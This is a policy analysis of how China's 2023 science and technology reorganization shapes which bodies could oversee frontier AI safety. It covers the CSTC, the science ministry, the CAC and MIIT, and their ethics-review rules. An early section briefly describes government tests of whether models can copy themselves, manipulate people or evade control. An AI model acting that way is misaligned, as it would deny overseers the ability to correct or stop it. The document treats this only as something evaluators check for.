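# Which Chinese institutions could oversee frontier AI safety after the 2023 science and technology reorganization

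## What would frontier AI oversight require of the Chinese state?

In March 2023 the Chinese Communist Party reorganized how China governs science and technology. It created the Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC), a Party body above the science ministry, to direct policy, and it removed several of the ministry's duties. The purpose was technological self-reliance, not AI safety. Since then Chinese companies have built AI models close to the most capable in the world, and Chinese authorities have begun to publish documents on the severe harm such models might do. But no Chinese agency is responsible for determining whether a particular model could do that harm. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a June briefing on the coming US-China talks about AI, concluded that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

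Several existing institutions could oversee frontier AI safety. Which of them could plausibly take responsibility for it depends partly on what oversight involves and partly on how authority works within the Chinese state.

### Frontier models and how governments test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model can fall behind the frontier within months. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them, lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, a freely downloadable Chinese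 model may be able to give a hacker the same help in about half a year that a leading closed model can give today.

Frontier risk evaluation tests whether a frontier model could cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks, help with weapons, or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The AI Security Institute looks for early signs of this by testing whether models can carry out AI research on their own, copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers.

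For misuse by people, a common measure is "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. The AI Security Institute has measured it by letting novices or computer science undergraduates use AI on potentially harmful tasks and seeing whether they do better. Another method is to give models a fixed set of questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the American government's testing centre. Its 600 chemistry questions cover topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same procedure could yield something useful or dangerous. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The company's research lead found it more surprising that models usually answered the questions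 they had flagged as potentially dangerous.

DualChem also suggests what a state needs before it can do this kind of testing. Experts had to curate the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training had to review them. The questions have to stay secret, because developers' models learn widely distributed tests, which inflates their scores. The government chose chemistry based on its own view of where the threats lay. An official can't decide whether to allow a model's release from a score of 67% alone. Somebody has to decide in advance what score is too high, and somebody must be able to act on it.

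AI safety institutes do much of this work. Elmgren and Guest's November 2024 article, *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, describes them as government-backed technical institutions that focus on the safety of advanced AI. Testing models is central to several of them, and many also do research, help write standards and work with their counterparts abroad. The British institute, part of the Cabinet Office, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before and after release. The American one, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's document of the same name.

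Neither body licenses models, and the British institute says its tests are not "government safety certificates". A Chinese copy of either would therefore provide knowledge about dangerous models but have no power to stop them. In 2025 China instead formed a network of existing institutes called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

### The layers of the party-state

China has two parallel hierarchies, one of the Communist Party and one of the state. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, calls them nominally separate but "functionally twinned", with the Party in ultimate control. The Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of most senior Party leaders around Xi Jinping, is at the top. Below it are the Party commissions, standing bodies of the Party's Central Committee that set policy across ministries. On the state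 side, the State Council, the cabinet under the premier, oversees the ministries and agencies of similar standing. One of these agencies is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which despite its name is the state's economic planning agency and not a Party commission. The ministries have institutes, laboratories and standards bodies beneath them.

Almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the level of the ministries, the NDRC and the internet regulator, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy. The bodies above them matter for direction and approval but seldom deal with regulatory detail, though the State Council did issue the major AI development plans of 2017 and 2025. Much of the technical work happens one level below the ministries. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT),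 for instance, relies on subordinate organizations to set standards and to test and certify products. A working system of frontier oversight would therefore probably need at least three layers: an institute that can run the tests, a ministry-level body that can turn the results into a binding rule, and someone senior enough to overrule the agencies that object.

Party leaders can use a leading small group for that last task. It brings the heads of several agencies together under a top leader to handle matters that cut across their mandates. A Party commission is the more formal version. The leading small group for cybersecurity first met in February 2014, chaired by Xi, with the premier and the senior propaganda official as his deputies. Its members came from both economic and technology policy and ideological and international security, according to an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an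 Australian think tank. The group met irregularly and left daily management to its secretariat.

In 2018 the Party raised this group to a commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Such an upgrade brings more resources and more power within the bureaucracy, according to *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. It does not make the body more open, however. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) could not find a public report of any meeting of the new commission. Outsiders mostly have to follow such a commission's work by watching the office that serves it.

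### One institution with two nameplates

That office is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator and the lead author of its binding AI rules. The CAC uses its state name when it issues licenses, imposes fines and meets foreign governments. Its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. A State Council notice of March 2018 called it "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. DigiChina points out that the Party name comes first in official usage. The banner on the CAC's website alternates between the Party's hammer and sickle and the state emblem.

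Being both a Party and a state body helps the CAC as a regulator. Its Party identity gives it more political clout than "mere" state ministries, according to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023). When the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022, it acted under its state name and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. It also does not publish its internal structure, its annual budget or the document that sets out its duties, all of which Chinese administrative agencies typically release. This secrecy makes it hard to establish who is responsible for frontier AI. Beijing could give the CAC an internal mandate to evaluate dangerous capabilities, and outsiders would not necessarily know. The science ministry took on a similar dual role in 2023, when it began hosting the CSTC's office.

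The nameplates matter because of rank. In Chinese administrative practice, a body can give binding orders to those below it in its own chain of command, but not to bodies of equal rank. Two ministries of equal rank have to negotiate, and if they fail, the dispute goes to whoever is above both. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international AI talks, but according to the Asia Society it lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry or the military. The Ministry of Commerce has more leverage through export controls, but the NDRC can step in over it in sensitive cases.

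An institution's formal rank only partly determines its power. The NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce are both ministry-level bodies, but the NDRC is more powerful. Sheehan warns that some lines on his organization charts show control that exists only on paper, while others show control that exists in practice but not on paper. This limits what experts can do about frontier AI. A laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability can report it upward, but it cannot order a company to withhold the model or another ministry to help.

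### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". It appears in the terms for workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but the Chinese translation of the name could have stayed the same.

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee issued a reform programme, known as the Third Plenum decision, which called for "oversight systems" for AI *anquan*. Elmgren and Guest translate the word as "safety" and consider the passage the most telling sign that some Chinese officials worry about catastrophic risks from AI. They point to its placement in a section on large-scale threats to the public, such as natural disasters. The placement is decent evidence of how the drafters were thinking. But the phrase could just as easily be a call to protect AI systems from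 hackers and the state from harmful AI content, and the drafters did not say which they meant.

Whether *anquan* is taken to mean safety or security affects which institution would oversee frontier AI. Safety in the sense of preventing accidents would suit scientists and engineers, and perhaps the ministry that funds them. Security would suit the CAC and the police. The CAC's record shows how broad the term can be. Sheehan writes that for most of the past five years it concentrated on the political risks of algorithms and AI models, under the heading of "content security", before it widened its attention to cyberattacks and other harms. A Chinese rule that requires an *anquan* assessment therefore does not prove that anyone has checked whether the model can help build a weapon. Sheehan keeps both meanings in the English name he gives for a new group at the national cybersecurity standards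 committee, the "AI Safety/Security Working Group".

### Five functions to join

The Asia Society briefing divides frontier AI governance into five functions, first for the United States and then for China. The table phrases each function as a question and adds the Chinese bodies that share responsibility for it. The sorting is approximate because most of these bodies could fit in more than one row.

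| Function | What someone has to settle | Chinese bodies with a share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | What can the model do, and how far can one trust the test? | Research institutes and laboratories, some of them under MIIT |
| National-security review | Does that ability threaten the state, its networks or the public? | The police and state security ministries, the military, the CAC |
| Industrial-policy judgement | What would a delay or a restriction cost the economy? | The NDRC, MIIT, the science ministry |
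| Diplomacy | What should China disclose to other governments, and ask of them? | The foreign ministry |
| Political authorization | Who can approve a decision that binds all the others? | The Politburo Standing Committee and the Party commissions |

On this account, the difficulty is an "expertise-authority gap", in which power and the ability to test models lie with different people. The United States has the same problem. CAISSI has more testing expertise than any other part of the American government but can only make recommendations. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have far more influence, but the risks of a frontier model extend well beyond network defence. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified review for models with advanced cyber capabilities and asked developers to volunteer up to 30 days of access before release. In October, Reuters' *US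 AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, which would at least bring some of the testers closer to the people who make decisions.

The Asia Society finds that China has technical institutions that may be able to assess models but may lack the authority to define national-security priorities. They also do not appear to have the links to the police system needed to test models under classified conditions. American laboratories have done such tests since April 2024, when the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency began assessing the developer Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment.

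The briefing's main evidence that the gap does damage is the first US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and National Security Council staff led it without the backing of institutions that had both technical capacity and authority over frontier models, and the channel did not survive the change of American administration. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a new president might well have dropped the talks even if many model testers had taken part.

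The Asia Society's list may also give diplomacy too much weight. The Asia Society drew it up with a bilateral dialogue in mind, so diplomacy makes up a fifth of it. Sheehan believes that, for now, the actions that matter most are the ones each country takes at home. A body could do much of the domestic oversight with hardly any diplomatic skill. Technical evaluation and political authorization are much harder to do without, because oversight requires both testing which models are dangerous and being able to authorize a halt.

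No single agency in Washington or Beijing combines all five functions, so a test that required all five would rule out every candidate. The functions can still be used to assess the Chinese candidates (the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, and MIIT with its institutes) by asking which functions each can perform with its own staff and whether it ranks high enough to get other bodies to perform the rest.

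## What did the 2023 reorganization change?

The reorganization changed the duties of all four candidates, which affects what each could do about frontier AI. The entire science ministry (MOST) became the CSTC's office and gave up much of its day-to-day work, a good deal of it to MIIT. The CAC lost part of its data policy role to a new agency under the NDRC.

A plenum of the Party's Central Committee first adopted the plan. The State Council then took the parts about its own ministries and agencies to the National People's Congress, China's parliament, where Xiao Jie, the State Council's secretary-general, presented them on 7 March 2023. He asked the congress to approve the changes to ministries such as MOST and left the changes to smaller agencies to the incoming State Council. He did not ask for a vote on the CSTC, which is a Party body. The full plan came out on 16 March.

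Xiao (2023), in *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明*, attributed the reform to other countries' competition with China in technology and their attempts to contain it. Xiao argued that China therefore had to concentrate its scientific resources on key technologies and become self-reliant sooner, which required stronger central Party leadership over science. Chemistry World noted that the United States and others had been tightening export controls aimed at China's AI and semiconductor industries. AI was therefore part of the background to the reform, as a technology that other countries might prevent China from developing. According to Asia Society's *Beijing’s Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States*, Chinese leaders had never before linked innovation so explicitly to rivalry with Washington.

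### A Party commission above the ministries

The CSTC replaced four leading groups. According to the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), it considers the main strategies, plans and policies for science and technology and chooses the major national research projects. It also decides how to organize the national laboratories and coordinates civilian with military technology.

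The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) published the fullest early analysis of the reform, *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023). It identifies three ways the CSTC outranks what it replaced. As a commission, the CSTC can issue authoritative documents in its own name, it belongs to the Party rather than the government, and it combines work that several groups previously divided. The premier, who traditionally controlled science policy directly, lost the most from this change. *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023) calls the CSTC the highest authority on science and technology, with jurisdiction over MOST.

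Naughton and colleagues describe three earlier Chinese bodies like the CSTC, each set up after a shock from abroad: the split with the Soviet Union, the sanctions after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, and the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The first, created in 1962 under Premier Zhou Enlai, coordinated 26 ministries and 900 other entities to build nuclear weapons and missiles. The CSTC is supposed to do something similar for a much longer list of technologies, through what officials call the "new-style whole-of-nation system". The government sets a target, usually a finished product, and assigns a lead organization to reach it with a consortium of laboratories, universities and companies. In one project on gallium nitride devices for high-frequency electronics, a research centre of a state-owned electronics group leads 21 participants, including 11 companies,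 of which only two are private.

The CSTC is modelled on a weapons programme, and its purpose is to get difficult things built. That experience could help with the part of frontier AI oversight that requires bringing together scarce experts from several ministries. It is much less useful for deciding that a company should hold back a finished product.

Chinese experts mostly described the change as a remedy for weak coordination. Caixin Global's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) quoted several of them. Xue Lan, who heads a college at Tsinghua University, said the aim was to strengthen Party leadership and central planning, and that a slimmer ministry did not mean a lower priority for science. Li Zhimin, a former education ministry official, said MOST used to have to negotiate with other departments for support for its policies. According to MacroPolo's *The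 Technocracy*, an analysis from a now-closed American think tank, the new arrangement is meant to change that. Earlier leading groups ended up as "cat herders" of agencies with roughly equal rank, but now that MOST is the CSTC's office, officials elsewhere will read whatever it issues as the will of the Politburo Standing Committee.

### What the science ministry lost and kept

MOST gained this closeness to power but lost a large part of its own work. The table lists the main transfers, including those that created the new data agency.

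| Duty | Who had it | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for high-tech industries, science parks, technology markets | MOST | MIIT |
| Technology for farming and the countryside | MOST | The agriculture ministry |
| Technology for social development, such as health and the environment | MOST | The NDRC, the environment ministry, the National Health Commission and others |
| Recruiting foreign experts | MOST | The human resources ministry |
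| Managing individual research projects | Four centres under MOST | The agriculture ministry, the National Health Commission and the National Natural Science Foundation |
| Planning for "Digital China", smart cities, sharing of public data | The CAC | The National Data Administration |
| Digital economy, big data strategy, digital infrastructure | The NDRC | The National Data Administration, which the NDRC manages |

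Research funding had caused the most complaints. According to Caixin Global, MOST managed more than 40 billion yuan of it in 2020, the largest share among the 40 central departments that fund research. Li objected that the same ministry made the plans, gave out the money and acted as "referee, athlete, and judge". Rao Yi, a biologist at Peking University, had proposed a similar reform with two colleagues in *Nature* in 2004. The government had already tried to take MOST out of project management in 2018, but four of the eight agencies that run research projects stayed under the ministry. Naughton and colleagues infer that its officials could not resist supporting their own favourites.

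In 2023 those four centres left MOST too. Two of them moved to the National Natural Science Foundation, which MOST still manages. According to budget figures collected by Naughton and colleagues, those two had nearly 19 billion of the four centres' roughly 24 billion yuan for science and technology in 2022. MOST no longer picks the projects, but it supervises the body that now handles about four-fifths of the money.

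Naughton and colleagues think that losing the high-tech zones probably hurt more. The 169 zones that existed in 2020 produced 13.3% of China's GDP, and their companies accounted for 49% of all corporate research spending. MIIT now oversees them, and Chemistry World called it the apparent winner of the reorganization. The transfer probably also gave MIIT more contact with the kind of companies a frontier evaluator would have to deal with. The leadership did not publish the detailed changes for MIIT and the health and environment authorities until October 2023. *MoSTly done* (2023), a note from the policy research firm Trivium China, took the delay as a sign of hard bargaining inside the government.

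MOST kept mainly strategic duties. It plans science policy, helps reform the research system, and oversees basic research, the national laboratories and the major national projects. It also kept international scientific cooperation, which could matter if Beijing ever wants its model testers to work with foreign ones. Another retained duty is building a system for the "supervision and evaluation" of science and technology. In his speech, Xiao wanted MOST to check whether research projects were being carried out properly and whether their results were worth the money. This suggests that the duty is narrower than its wording, which could be read to include evaluating AI models.

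### Data policy moves to the economic planners

The same plan created the National Data Administration, which coordinates the rules and infrastructure for using data in the economy and whose staff work under the NDRC. The CAC gave up its planning for "Digital China", its coordination of smart cities and its role in getting departments to share data. DigiChina's *Establishing the National Data Administration* (2023) provides the clauses in English. The agency opened in October 2023 with five departments and the rank of a vice-ministry, according to Lingua Sinica, a reference site on Chinese-language media. That rank is too low for it to give orders to the CAC or MIIT.

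The CAC lost responsibility for the economic side of data policy but kept data security, and it still leads the security reviews and the controls on sending data abroad. Xiao told the congress that data security arrangements would stay broadly the same. The China Project's *China’s new National Data Bureau* interprets the change as an attempt to separate development from security, after several years in which strict data rules had sometimes hurt business. For example, Chinese suppliers of metals for electronics had become reluctant to share information with foreign customers.

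Moving some of the work of promoting the digital economy from the CAC to the NDRC probably strengthened the CAC's claim to oversee frontier AI more than it weakened it. A regulator that has to promote the digital economy has a reason to be lenient with the companies it supervises. But the reform moved only data policy, and the plan contains no general rule against one agency both promoting and regulating a technology. MIIT received more promotional work and kept its role in testing and standards.

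### Research tied to political goals

Naughton and colleagues thought most of the reform's measures were reasonable ways to limit the damage, if one accepts that research should serve the leadership's immediate goals. They doubted that premise. They expected that subordinating research to security, withdrawing from international science and relying less on market incentives would do China serious harm. They also doubted that the leadership had a coherent strategy, because Xi wanted breakthroughs, practical products and basic science all at once and did not seem to face the trade-offs.

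The government had promised to raise basic research to 8% of all research spending by 2025, but in 2022 its share fell from 6.5% to 6.3%. Officials also stretched the category to include more work with a practical mission, and the agencies that manage research now have to show that it meets national needs. The Asia Society warned that a narrow focus on a few "bottleneck" technologies could come at the expense of the wider research system, and that scattering MOST's duties might make policy harder to coordinate. MacroPolo thought the CSTC had more power than its predecessors but was unsure that so many ministries, laboratories and companies would comply.

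None of these critics was writing about AI safety, but their criticism applies to it directly. Research into loss of control does not replace an imported component or produce anything a consortium could deliver. Because the system funds national needs, this research will get serious money only if the leadership declares it a national need. That could happen quickly, since the centralization that worries Naughton and colleagues would let a few leaders change the priorities. Until then, a Chinese laboratory that wants to test models for dangerous capabilities has to compete for funds with projects that fit the official goals better.

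### Is AI safety in anyone's mandate?

The complete Chinese text of the plan, *中共中央 国务院印发《党和国家机构改革方案》*, published on the Party website 12371.cn in 2023, does not contain the term for artificial intelligence. The word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, occurs twice, once in the CAC's Party name and once in a passage about national security in Hong Kong and Macao. The plan did not give any ministry, commission or agency the task of assessing dangerous technology.

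The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission comes closest to being an overseer of frontier AI safety. The 2023 reorganization plan changed it from a coordinating body of the State Council into an "academic and professional expert committee" led by the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC). This brought it nearer to the Party leadership but removed its formal role in coordinating ministries. It can advise the people who could authorize a decision on a dangerous model, but the plan does not give it the power to make that decision itself.

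The omission does not show a decision against AI oversight. ChatGPT had been public for only about three months when Xiao spoke, while the redesign of the science system had been under way since 2018. The plan also names hardly any individual technologies. The CSTC's remit covers "major strategic, directional, and overall issues" in science and technology, which is broad enough to include frontier AI if the leadership wants it to. The CSTC could discuss the subject or order research on it without a new mandate.

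The CSTC's remit is limited to planning, choosing projects and coordinating, and does not include regulating companies. Soon after the commission became public, The Diplomat predicted that it would follow the CAC and grow into a "super-agency" with power from the laboratory to the market. But the CAC built up its authority through the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and the reform plan gives the CSTC no comparable legal powers.

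The system that the CSTC took over treated AI as something to develop. Naughton and colleagues list "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" among 16 national megaprojects for the years to 2030. They also quote Yang Hongshan of Renmin University, who used AI applications as an example of a field where companies were already doing well and the state should protect their drive. Neither the planners' enthusiasm for AI nor Yang's preference for state restraint left much room for safety oversight.

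### What the commission has done since

The date of the CSTC's first meeting is uncertain. MOST mentioned the meeting in a post on 17 July 2023, but hardly anyone noticed until state media drew attention to it on 20 August, as Zheng reported in *China’s new Communist Party body to drive tech self-reliance*. The Diplomat dates the meeting to 10 July, but according to South China Morning Post's *Mystery around China’s new science and tech body a sign of secrecy*, MOST's own staff met that day to study the results. Trivium China's *Hush, hush, hurry hurry sci-tech come to Xi* (2023) places the meeting in the spring. It is clear only that the meeting took place by 10 July. Unlike the CSTC, the other new Party bodies had started work with official media coverage.

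Naughton and colleagues, the Asia Society and The China Project all expected Xi to chair the CSTC, but state media later disclosed that the chair was Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and former materials researcher who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee. Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China’s New Central Science and Technology Commission*, takes this to mean that Xi wanted someone who knows science. Ding outranks every minister, but he might still find it hard to prevail over the CAC in a dispute about AI, because Xi chaired the group from which the CAC's commission grew.

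Goodrich pieced together the commission's work from notices by local governments and ministries. The commission had met at least three times by January 2024 and seems to meet about every three months. It approved a megaproject on exploring and mining the deep earth, and its office approved a laboratory in Xinjiang for extracting very deep oil. In November 2023 the commission chose Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong Greater Bay Area as international centres of innovation. Ministries report to its office twice a year on their research projects.

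MacroPolo found firmer evidence that the CSTC has power over other agencies. Acting through MOST, the CSTC made MIIT, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering adopt guidelines that put their main state-funded research projects under its oversight. This is the best precedent so far for the CSTC directing other ministries. It worked because the CSTC influences who gets public research money, which matters less to a company that trains its models with private money.

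Goodrich found hardly any public mention of the CSTC in connection with AI or semiconductors, although he was nearly certain that it was working on both in private. MOST's statements fit the original purpose of the reform. *优化重大科技创新组织机制* (Yin, 2025), an article by the science minister, is about organizing breakthroughs in core technologies and mentions AI as the driver of a new stage in scientific research.

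MOST has since become more secretive too. In January 2025 it gave many of its departments names that reveal nothing about their work, according to *Greater secrecy in science and tech makes China's progress harder to decipher*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The Department of Basic Research, for instance, became "Department I". Michael Frank, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the South China Morning Post that a commission can easily hide its meeting notes but will struggle to hide what laboratories, companies and investors do. Outsiders who want to know whether the CSTC has taken up AI safety will probably learn more from research grants and the laboratories that receive them than from the commission itself.

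## Could the science ministry take on frontier AI oversight?

MOST was at the centre of Chinese AI policy for several years before the reorganization. The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Sheehan thinks MOST was probably the plan's lead author and is certain that the ministry led its implementation. Calero, who compared five Chinese AI governance proposals for CSET, found that the plan set ambitious goals without specifying who was responsible for them. MOST's influence over AI therefore came more from practice than from a written mandate, which made it easier for other ministries to take over parts of the work later.

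### The case for the ministry

MOST's expert committees wrote some of China's earliest principles for AI. One of them, the New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, issued a set of governance principles and then, in September 2021, a code of ethics. The code has six basic requirements, including that AI be controllable and trustworthy, and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. It isn't law, but in December 2024 Chongqing's science bureau cited it, alongside national legislation, as a basis for the city's guidance on ethics review. According to Sheehan, the committees' principles also influenced the wording of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which presents China's position to other governments.

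MOST then helped make ethics review compulsory. In July 2021 one of its departments published a draft policy, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (available in English from CSET). The draft called for reviews of research that could endanger lives, social stability, privacy or the environment. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version in March 2022. MOST and nine other bodies, including the military's science and technology committee, issued detailed rules in September 2023.

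According to the notice that issued those rules, the CSTC approved them about six months after it was created. The commission's published remit does not include regulating companies, but companies have to follow these rules. The approval is therefore the best evidence so far that the commission can do more than plan research.

MOST also has unusually good access to the leadership, because the science minister, Yin Hejun, runs the CSTC's office. MOST's experts could send a warning about loss of control to Ding Xuexiang on the Politburo Standing Committee without the CAC or the NDRC having to agree first. This access matters because loss of control is a long-term risk that scientists still dispute and no regulator has a pressing reason to raise. MOST also has some international experience with AI safety, since one of its vice-ministers represented China at the British AI Safety Summit in 2023.

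The ministry has recently shown some interest in keeping machines under human control. On 30 November 2026 it issued guidelines on research into intelligent robots (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). The AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission drafted them. The reform had placed this commission, an expert body, under the CSTC. The guidelines require that people be able to pause, adjust or stop a robot. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, they set extra requirements for highly autonomous robots that keep learning and adapt their behaviour. Developers of these robots should monitor whether learning makes supervision less effective, and should specify which decisions need a person's confirmation. Science and Technology Daily, the ministry's newspaper, adds that developers should repeat the risk assessment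 after a major upgrade or a gain in autonomy.

Much of this would suit a policy on loss of control of frontier models. But the guidelines cover robots, and People's Daily reported that they are for researchers' reference, so they are not binding. The same subcommittee wrote guidelines on brain-computer interfaces, which MOST issued on the same terms in February 2024. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) describes another MOST guideline, issued in July 2025, on self-driving technology.

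Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, told Science and Technology Daily that robots need special care because an algorithm's mistake may be reversible in software but not in the physical world. That is a weak reason to worry less about frontier models, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a cyberattack can do lasting damage even when no robots are involved.

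### How ethics review works

MOST has had only a small role in most of China's binding AI rules. Calero notes that the 2023 measures on generative AI, which the CAC wrote, assign tasks to eight kinds of government department, including science and technology. Sheehan describes MOST's current role in domestic AI regulation as largely indirect. Ethics review is the main exception, so it is the fairest test of whether MOST could oversee frontier models.

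CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is an English translation of the 2023 rules, which took effect on 1 December that year. Any university, company or other organization whose AI research involves ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee. The committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and people from other organizations. Researchers submit their plans, the risks they foresee and how they will address them. At least five members normally meet to discuss the application, and two thirds of those present must approve it. The committee usually has 30 days to decide. It then checks approved work about once a year and can suspend or end it.

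Some research also has to pass a review by outside experts. The 2023 list has seven entries, including the modification of human embryos and clinical studies of brain implants. Three entries could cover AI models or systems:

- systems that merge people with computers and strongly affect their behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilize public opinion or steer social awareness
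- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

For these, a ministry or provincial authority convenes a panel of at least five leading experts from the field, plus specialists in areas such as ethics and law. Two thirds of the panel must agree. When the experts judge whether the first review was reasonable, they must consider "the requirements of technology development" and the state of Chinese science. The organization's own committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, and checks the work at least every six months.

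The timing of these ethics reviews would be useful for frontier oversight. A developer needs a CAC filing before it launches a public service, but the review applies to the research itself. Ethics review could therefore cover a model that a company uses only internally, perhaps to write code or help train the next model. Some loss-of-control risks would first appear at that stage.

The substance of the reviews is much less suited to frontier AI. The list does not mention cyberattacks, weapons or models that evade their operators' control. A general-purpose model would most easily qualify for review because it can influence public opinion, and a panel concerned with that might never ask whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. The rules also do not require independent testing of the model. Reviewers judge documents and explanations, most of which come from the applicants.

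MOST has little power to enforce the rules. It gives overall guidance, publishes the list and runs a national database in which organizations register their committees and their high-risk projects. Local authorities and the ministry for the industry concerned supervise the reviews, and the agency with jurisdiction punishes violations. If the state funded the research, the body that manages the project investigates. Before 2023 that body would often have been one of MOST's own centres, but MOST has since lost them. The rules don't give MOST inspectors or a testing laboratory. Sheehan describes such technical bodies under the CAC and MIIT but mentions none under MOST.

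### MIIT takes over the AI rules

MIIT, not MOST, led the next set of rules, the trial measures for AI ethics review and services. It published a draft on 7 August 2025, which is available as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). According to the official Chinese text, document number 75 of 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies issued the final measures on 20 March 2026, effective the same day. Digital Policy Alert also gives 20 March as the date of adoption. Later dates refer to publication. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that MIIT announced the measures on 3 April. Sheehan dates the final version to 2025, but only the draft appeared that year.

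The table compares who does what under the two sets of rules.

| Task | General rules of 2023 | AI rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the drafting | MOST | MIIT |
| Overall guidance on science ethics | MOST | MOST |
| Responsibility for AI ethics | Local authorities and the ministry for the industry | MIIT, with other departments |
| List of research that needs outside experts | MOST | MIIT and MOST, with other departments |
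| Official interpretation | MOST | MIIT, with other departments |

The procedure is mostly the same as in 2023, with more detail on AI. Applicants have to describe their algorithms, data and testing methods. Reviewers consider whether the model can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) likens the system to the regulation of pharmaceuticals or medical research. Medical research is the better comparison because in both systems a committee inside the institution can approve the work, whereas a pharmaceutical company can't approve its own drug.

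The draft measures required ethics committees only of organizations "with the necessary prerequisites", but MIIT removed this condition from the final version, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). An organization with no committee, or an inadequate one, can hire an outside service centre. These centres may also carry out the expert re-review for the authorities, but one centre can't do both for the same project.

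Another change, which has had less attention, makes the measures weaker on frontier risk. The draft asked applicants to assess the risks from "the intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, but the final text requires only the risks from its expected application. Applicants therefore no longer have to address misuse or abuse, such as someone using a model for hacking or poisoning. A committee could still ask about these risks, because the measures list only the main documents required.

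The measures keep the same three categories of AI research for re-review by outside experts, but they exempt any AI activity that already needs registration, a filing or a permit if that process covers ethics. MIIT's science and technology department said this would ease the burden on companies. The exemption could apply to many generative AI services for the public, which need a CAC filing. Expert re-review would then matter most for research that never reaches the public, where it depends heavily on developers recognizing that their work is on the list.

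MIIT's department did not explain why its ministry took the lead, but the 2023 rules suggest a reason. They let the ministry responsible for an industry write special ethics rules for it, and the National Health Commission already had its own rules for medical research. The reorganization put MIIT in charge of policy for high-tech industries, which made it the obvious ministry to write ethics rules for AI. MIIT also has institutes that can do the technical work. According to Concordia AI, one of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), plans to help write standards for the reviews and is considering its own service centre.

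The purpose of the measures also fits an industry ministry. They include a chapter on services and promotion, and MIIT presented them as a way to secure the industry's "high-quality development". MIIT has since extended its lead. In May it started trials in provinces with national AI pilot zones and called for a national network to monitor ethical risks (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026). In July it helped guide an international action plan (Xinhua, *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*, 2026).

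MOST's experience with ethics review therefore counts against it as a future regulator of frontier AI. It wrote the general rules and the CSTC approved them, but when the government wanted detailed rules for AI, another ministry took charge. The CSTC either couldn't prevent this or, more likely, saw no reason to.

### An adviser with money

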